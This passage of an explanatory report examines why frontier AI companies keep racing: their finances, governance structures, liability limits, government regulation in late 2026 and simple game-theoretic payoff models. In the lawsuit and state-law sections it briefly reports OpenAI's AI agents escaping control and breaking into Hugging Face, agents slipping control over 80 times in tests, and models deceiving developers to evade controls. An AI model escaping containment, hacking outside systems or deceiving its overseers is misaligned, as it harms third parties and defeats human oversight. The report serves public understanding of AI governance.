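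Delaying a release and pausing training have different costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A pause would not cancel its computing contracts, but Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve customers. It might then need less of the short-term capacity that pushed it into a loss. The greater cost would come later, if a rival had a better model to sell.

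Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chipmaker Broadcom has offered loans to help pay for chips, at 9% compound interest. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, it would owe about $3.8 billion in interest after a year. If growth slows, a company with terms like these can lose access to money just as it needs more.

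The IPO loosened this constraint. Google and the chipmaker AMD paid $12.5 billion for shares, which replaced an equal amount of conditional financing with cash that Anthropic can use now. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. Adding the $117 billion gives about $264 billion, more than three and a half times the payments due on its commitments within the year.

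Anthropic could therefore survive a delay of several months. It could not meet its commitments through 2030 from those reserves alone, so a permanent stop would probably ruin it unless its suppliers agreed to new terms. Commitments this large are a strong reason to keep releasing models, but these figures don't show that the commitments determined the date of any particular release.

### Google and Meta can afford to wait

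Google's parent, Alphabet, took in just over $400 billion in 2025 and made a profit of about $132 billion, mostly from advertising. Meta took in about $201 billion and made a profit of about $60 billion. Either company could hold back an AI model for a year and still pay its bills.

Both companies race anyway. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was a greater risk. A company that doesn't need the money now can still fear losing its place in the next big market. Anthropic and OpenAI would have this reason to hurry even if they had no debts.

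Google also profits when its rival Anthropic moves quickly. It owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the IPO, and Amazon owned 14.6%. Both supply Anthropic with computing power, as do Microsoft and SpaceX. If Anthropic slowed down, these companies might gain customers for their own AI but lose some of the value of their contracts or shares. None of the private buyers in the IPO received shares with general voting rights, so their influence would have to come mainly from contracts. Zinner notes that having contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

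### Who can tell a company to stop?

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit so that it would have no duty to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, with investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment for the first backers. The nonprofit's board still controlled the business, and on November 17, 2023, it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

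After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Employees had reasons to support him that included loyalty and anger at how the board had handled the dismissal. They also stood to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, which the dismissal put at risk. The board could legally remove Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff and investors.

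In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. OpenAI also removed the limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Mostly the same people sit on both boards.

Anthropic has been a PBC from the start. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares, also describes a special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. They can use this to elect the other three directors. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders if the founders agree.

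On paper, then, the trust can appoint a majority that would put safety first. In practice, its independence is harder to judge:

- The trust agreement is not public. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.
- Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.
- In October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. If the other six directors split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote.

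The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers them good overseers of a company but not specialists in AI safety.

Founder control is simpler at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet's founders, together hold a narrow majority of its votes. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, though he owns a much smaller part of the company. Musk controls SpaceX through a similar arrangement. If Zuckerberg or Musk decided to slow down, outside shareholders could not outvote him, but board members could not easily force him to slow down either.

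### What may directors sacrifice for safety?

Directors have more legal freedom than the phrase "duty to shareholders" suggests. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations, whose directors should promote the company's value for its shareholders. But courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision made in good faith, so directors could delay a dangerous model because an accident might bring lawsuits, new laws or a loss of customers. Their legal position would be weaker if they admitted that the delay wouldn't benefit the company, even in the long run, and that they wanted it only for the good of humanity.

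The duty also does not fully cover catastrophic risk. In 2024, a Delaware court dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that the company's pursuit of profit harmed the rest of the economy, and so harmed investors who own shares in many companies. The court held that directors owe their duty to people as shareholders of that company, not as owners of other investments. Harm to the wider economy can therefore hurt most of a company's shareholders without giving its directors a duty to prevent it.

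Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic or OpenAI, must balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. They may give up profit for safety without having to claim that doing so will increase profit later. But the law doesn't specify how much weight safety should get, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so members of the public can't sue directors for choosing profit. A company can also give up PBC status, as xAI did in 2024, a year after it was founded as a PBC.

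OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule. Before OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can also halt a release. On paper, these powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, which chooses directors but does not itself decide on releases.

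None of these bodies is publicly known to have blocked a model launch, though one may have done so privately. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, declined in 2025 to say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Management can also delay a model before directors have to step in, and both companies have chosen delays or pauses of their own. Still, no public example shows whether a board could stop a valuable product against the chief executive's wishes.

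Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies with "mission guardians" that can override investors. They count only three: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's guardians ended up in open conflict with its owner, Unilever. Three cases are too few for a failure rate, but at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the guardians' legal powers proved weaker than they looked.

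Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because its structure includes a duty to humanity. Investors still bought a record amount, which means either that they accept the possibility of a costly sacrifice or that they don't expect one.

### Why does liability deter so little?

A company that expected to pay for every harm it caused would have a reason to be careful, whatever its directors believed. This reason is weak for a catastrophe because the company can lose no more than its assets, as in the two-firm game. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for the harm it does.

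Suppose a company has assets worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A safety measure that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point prevents an expected loss of $100 billion. The company saves at most $10 billion, since it can lose only its $1 trillion. If the measure costs $50 billion, society should want the company to pay for it, but liability alone doesn't make it worthwhile for the company. The company would lose no more if the catastrophe did $100 trillion of damage, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

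*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes several distortions in how frontier AI companies weigh safety. The companies are in what the paper calls an existential race for market share, which pushes them to invest too much in capabilities relative to safety. A manager who falls behind can lose customers within months, whereas a lawsuit over a rare disaster may never come. Safety research also costs a lot up front, and rivals can benefit from the results without paying. An accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant in 1979, would damage every AI company's reputation, so each bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Overconfidence adds to the problem, as it does in many young industries.

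Trout also separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt strangers. Customers can stop buying a dangerous product, which gives its maker a reason to fix it even without a lawsuit. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers, who have no such power.

Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance. If an insurer had to pay for a disaster, it would want to inspect the company and charge more for dangerous behavior, or refuse coverage. But insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays, and insurers have sometimes competed by charging and checking too little. Trout therefore favors a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialized insurer the AI companies own jointly. He would not let a company meet the requirement with an insurer it owns alone.

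Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would gain from more demand for insurance, though it did not fund the paper. His proposal could make a real difference for a disaster costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but it can't fully solve the problem for much larger ones, because insurers can run out of money too. Insurers would also have to set prices without past catastrophes of this kind to learn from, although Trout points out that they have learned to price nuclear power and terrorism risks with little data.

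### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

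California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during tests, though it had told the public about only 27 of them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He added that since the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

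The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earned about every five minutes in the third quarter. If it counted each customer whom OpenAI misled, the total could reach billions, though even $1 billion would require the state to prove 200,000 violations by each defendant.

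Two of Bonta's other demands could matter more. He wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants the court to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that the whole community shares, and to order the company to change its conduct. Such an order avoids the main weakness of liability because a court can impose it before a catastrophe happens, and it doesn't depend on how much money the company has.

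### What do the documents show about motive?

The most direct evidence about founders' motives comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused Altman and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman of abandoning the charity he had helped fund. In 2017, Brockman wrote in a private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The founders were arguing at the time over whether to create a for-profit company and who should control it.

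Brockman's journal shows that he had his own fortune in mind when he thought about the company's structure. The entry doesn't establish the critics' claim that greed led OpenAI to drop its mission, because he could want a billion dollars and also believe that OpenAI needed far more capital than donors would give. Emails from the same period show that Musk agreed that OpenAI needed the capital. He wanted a for-profit company too, with himself as chief executive and, at first, a majority of the shares. The founders were arguing about power at least as much as about money. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, objected that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over AGI.

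Personal wealth doesn't easily explain why Altman keeps building. He told Congress in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, although he has invested in companies that do business with it. Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave about $4 billion. The pledge makes private luxury a less convincing motive, but a founder who wants to fund good causes also has a reason to want the shares to rise.

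Evidence about particular releases shows their timing more clearly than the companies' motives. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff. The employees' account is good evidence that a deadline put pressure on safety testing. OpenAI may plausibly have chosen the date to upstage Google, but the main evidence for this is that the two events were a day apart.

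Google behaved in a similar way without needing the money, since it was making tens of billions of dollars in annual profit. The pressure came from a rival's product. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled members of her team who had judged that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. She said that she had wanted senior executives to make the decision, and that Google was releasing Bard as a limited experiment.

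### Does safety research need the revenue?

The companies' defenders reply that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. Training one costs billions of dollars, which neither universities nor charities have been able to pay. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety work requires being at the frontier, and it now needs customers to fund that. On this view, revenue makes the safety research possible, and a company that gave up that revenue would leave frontier development to others.

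The argument is a strong reason to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker reason to push the frontier forward. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR study leading companies' models without training competing models, though they depend on those companies for access. A company could also study its strongest model for longer before building the next one. It would need enough revenue to pay for that research, but not necessarily the growth that its computing contracts now require.

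Revenue does not automatically go to safety either. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. In May 2024, while OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly, Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power.

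## What have governments done, and what have they left undone?

A law that applied to every company would ease much of the pressure from competition and money, because no company would fall behind its rivals by obeying it. One explanation for why the leaders keep building is that governments won't pass such a law. In the Axios article *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for pacing.

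The US Congress has not passed binding rules for frontier AI companies. California and the European Union already have them, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic take two models offline within hours. But none of these governments has a rule designed to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? |
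|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not directly | Yes, within the EU |
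| US export controls | In force | 20 years in prison for willful violations | Not directly | Yes, by barring foreigners' access |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | None | No | No |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | No | Yes, for public services in China |

### Federal policy up to June 2026

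On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which a president can issue without Congress. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), more than any known model had used at the time. These companies also had to share the results of their safety tests, but the order didn't let any official block a model.

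President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, treats the repeal as a sign that Trump wanted to regulate AI more lightly. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety." A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Trump's science adviser, Kratsios (2026), recalled that speech as an effort to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity.

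Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on May 21, 2026, but rejected the draft hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On June 2 he signed a weaker version.

The June order gave three agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to decide which models were powerful enough for government review, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. Companies could then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to a month before releasing it. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims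 authority to require a license for developing or distributing a model.

The public also could not see how the reviews worked. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wanted the government to have the power to block releases that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

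### How the government took two models offline

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed that order, the government used its existing export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that evening.

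Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the US government's export controls on Anthropic's models the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the action the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

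The directive shows that Washington can act quickly, but the way officials used it makes a poor model for regulation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak," a method of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but officials had given it only verbal evidence.

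Anthropic also said in the statement that the law should let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Without such a process, outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from a political one. The National (2026) noted that the White House, though committed to deregulation, had been willing to regulate Anthropic, which had earlier refused to remove protections from its technology.

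The restrictions didn't last long. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the government let some US companies use Mythos again on June 26. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

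The directive didn't stop Anthropic from training models, but it may have slowed the company's research because foreign staff couldn't use its best ones. A government could probably use export controls to make frontier research much harder, but they are poorly suited to that purpose. They regulate who gets access to a technology, and a model can be dangerous even if only Americans use it.

### Trump's answer to the warnings

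When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for more government oversight in September 2026, Trump led the opposition. On September 14 he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy," according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vance and other leading Republicans urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House.

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI.) The company signers were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; no one signed for Microsoft.

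Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training as well as after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
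- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also compared it to a constitution. Vance presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The signatories, however, left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time."

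The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls.

The promise about boards is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models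 before the auditor reported anything.

Still, the accord has some value. It commits six rivals to similar steps, and two of them, Meta and SpaceX, have leaders who had been less willing than Amodei to accept outside checks. It may also have slightly more legal force than Trump's phrase suggests. The Federal Trade Commission has often sued companies that broke public promises about privacy, and it could bring a similar case against a company that skipped an audit it had promised.

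The accord does less to build trust between companies. In the race models, outside evaluators help because they show each firm whether its rivals are keeping their commitments. Under the accord, the auditors report to each company's own board. Unless a company publishes the results, its rivals will learn little about what it is doing in private.

### The record of Congress

Congress has passed some laws on AI, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But it has not passed a law that limits how companies develop frontier models or requires them to test those models for catastrophic risks.

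Congress has had warnings and proposals about AI for years. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards, but little followed. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

One of the most ambitious proposals came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft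 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act followed in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) said it could become the first comprehensive US framework for overseeing frontier AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems during tests. He also pushed for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Congress had not passed the bill by December.

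### The laws in California and New York

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days;
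- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks;
- regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

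The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The duty to report on internal use is especially valuable because a company can use a powerful model to develop its successor for months before the public hears about either model.

Each company writes its own safety framework, however, so SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises. Releasing a model that fails a certain test would break the law if the company's framework commits it to withholding such a model, but the state can't add that commitment to a framework that lacks it. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

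The rules on incidents might also fail to cover an escape like the one OpenAI's agents made in July. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must separately report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, now closely resembles California's law. Like California's, it requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The legislature had passed a stronger bill that would have banned companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and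 cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives regulators much more power over releases. Since August 2025, it has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of these models must document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

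The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. It must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

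Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For Alphabet, that would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

The Commission has less power over training. The duties mainly apply to companies that put a model on the European market, so a company could train a model in the United States, keep it for its own researchers, and stay largely out of the Commission's reach. The Commission could make training less profitable by blocking sales to European customers, but it couldn't easily order the company to stop.

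In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Some duties will now begin in December 2027 and the rest in August 2028. Critics can fairly call this a retreat, but it left in force the rules that matter more for catastrophic risk, which are those for the most powerful general-purpose models.

### Britain and China

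Britain has relied on its AI Security Institute, which has some of the best government experts on testing frontier models. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but repeatedly delayed the bill after winning the election. In late 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed the idea.

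China has required more of AI companies before a release than the United States has. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register many of their services with the government and pass a security assessment. Officials largely check for political content that the Communist Party forbids, so passing is weak evidence that a model couldn't escape human control. The rules also exempt AI that a company researches and develops but doesn't offer to the public.

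After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. It would not limit how fast either country's companies develop AI, even if both sides keep to it.

### Why has Washington moved so slowly?

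Rivalry with China is the reason for avoiding regulation that best fits the administration's own language. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and officials worry that rules for American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. This is a serious objection to a long American pause, but a much weaker one to audits or incident reports, which take little time compared with training a model. The government also kept Anthropic's best models offline for most of June, so it evidently can tolerate a delay of a few weeks.

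Partisan deadlock explains only part of the delay. Senator Rick Scott of Florida doubted that a Congress unable to pass a budget could deal with AI, but ABC News noted that Congress and the White House had acted together quickly in the financial crisis and the pandemic. AI also doesn't divide people neatly along party lines. The leftist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon spoke at the same AI conference in September, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, so Trump's opposition probably mattered at least as much as disagreement between the parties.

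Max Stier, who runs the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, said political leaders were not showing an understanding of the crisis. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has never replaced it. If Anthropic's account of the June directive is right, the executive branch also made a major decision on thin technical evidence. But a lack of expertise is a bad reason not to require disclosure, because regulators gain expertise partly by seeing what companies know.

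The evidence of industry influence is strongest for the June order. Trump dropped the earlier draft at the last moment, reportedly because of Sacks's concerns, and according to Linklaters, the final order was friendlier to industry than leaked drafts had suggested. On November 30, Sacks attacked Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they govern, and argued that big companies could afford the costs but small ones could not. But the industry is divided. By September, the heads of several leading companies were asking for oversight, and Trump still refused.

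Congress also tends to wait for a disaster. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive. The country can recover from a bank failure or a bridge collapse and write better rules, but the first AI disaster could be fatal if it were large enough.

### What could the new Congress change?

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and voters' anger about AI data centers helped them in key races, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Voters who oppose data centers don't necessarily want limits on superintelligence, so the result isn't a clear mandate for rules on catastrophic risk. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new majority could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but won't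 end the patchwork of state laws.

Oversight is the easiest of these because it doesn't need Trump's signature. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027 and can issue subpoenas, which legally require witnesses to testify or hand over documents. They could demand the results of companies' safety tests, records of models escaping their controls and the auditors' reports promised under the accord. They could also ask the administration to explain its June directive.

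A new law will be much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support. They will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Their best chance of a binding rule may be to put the accord's steps into law, since Trump and the companies have already endorsed them.

They could also attach such a rule to the annual defense bill, which presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

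## Do companies race because they expect governments not to act?

Leaders who ask for binding rules while they train ever more capable models may simply not expect the rules to come. Someone who thinks this way can mean everything he says about the danger and still decide to build. His argument would run as follows:

1. If one company holds back, the risk hardly falls.
2. If a binding rule held every company back, the risk would fall a great deal.
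3. No such rule will come in time.
4. So a company does better to continue.

A company could reach this conclusion without believing that a rule would help. But that belief explains why the people who keep building also ask governments to restrain them.

### How likely must a rule be?

The two-firm example shows how much can depend on a forecast about politics. Take a firm that counts its loss from a catastrophe as 400, which puts it in the range where it does best to match its rival. Suppose the rival will never slow down unless a government makes it. If *q* is the chance of that happening, the firm's expected payoffs are:

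- Racing: 16.5*q* − 40(1 − *q*)
- Pacing: 27.5*q* − 51.5(1 − *q*)

Racing and pacing have equal payoffs when *q* is about 51%. If *q* is 30%, the firm races, because racing gives about −23 and pacing about −28. If *q* rises to 70% and the firm's view of the danger stays the same, it paces, because pacing gives about 4 and racing about −0.5.

Two leaders could therefore agree about the risk but behave differently because one thinks governments are less likely to act. This applies only to firms in the middle range of L, because firms with a lower L race and firms with a higher L pace, whatever they expect governments to do.

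However, a law would restrict the firm as well as its rival. The 51% figure still applies if a firm that had prepared to race would lose 11 when the law took effect, perhaps on data centers it could no longer fully use. But if the firm could stop without losing anything, it would do best to keep racing until the law took effect, even if the law was 90% likely.

### A rule on its way can speed up the race

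A firm that expects a law soon may even hurry to get ahead of it. Suppose both firms know that a law will make them pace from next year. A firm that races alone until then builds a head start, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 6%. If both race for the year, neither gains a lead and the chance of catastrophe is 7%. These numbers are invented too. With L at 400, the payoffs to the firm are:

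| | Rival rushes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rushes | 18.5 | 32.4 |
| Firm waits | 13.6 | 27.5 |

Rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms rush and end up with 18.5 instead of the 27.5 they would get if neither rushed. The law still helps, since without it both would race indefinitely and get −40. It would help more if it took effect at once or limited each company to the capabilities it had when lawmakers introduced the bill.

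There is little evidence that expecting governments not to act has led any AI company to hurry, perhaps because no law that would slow training has come close to passing.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company reasoning this way. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

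The promise always had an exception for rivals, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

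Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer of very powerful models make a strong argument that those models won't cause a catastrophe, and that outside bodies with authority over all developers judge those arguments. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations alone. If careful companies paused and others didn't, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

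In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

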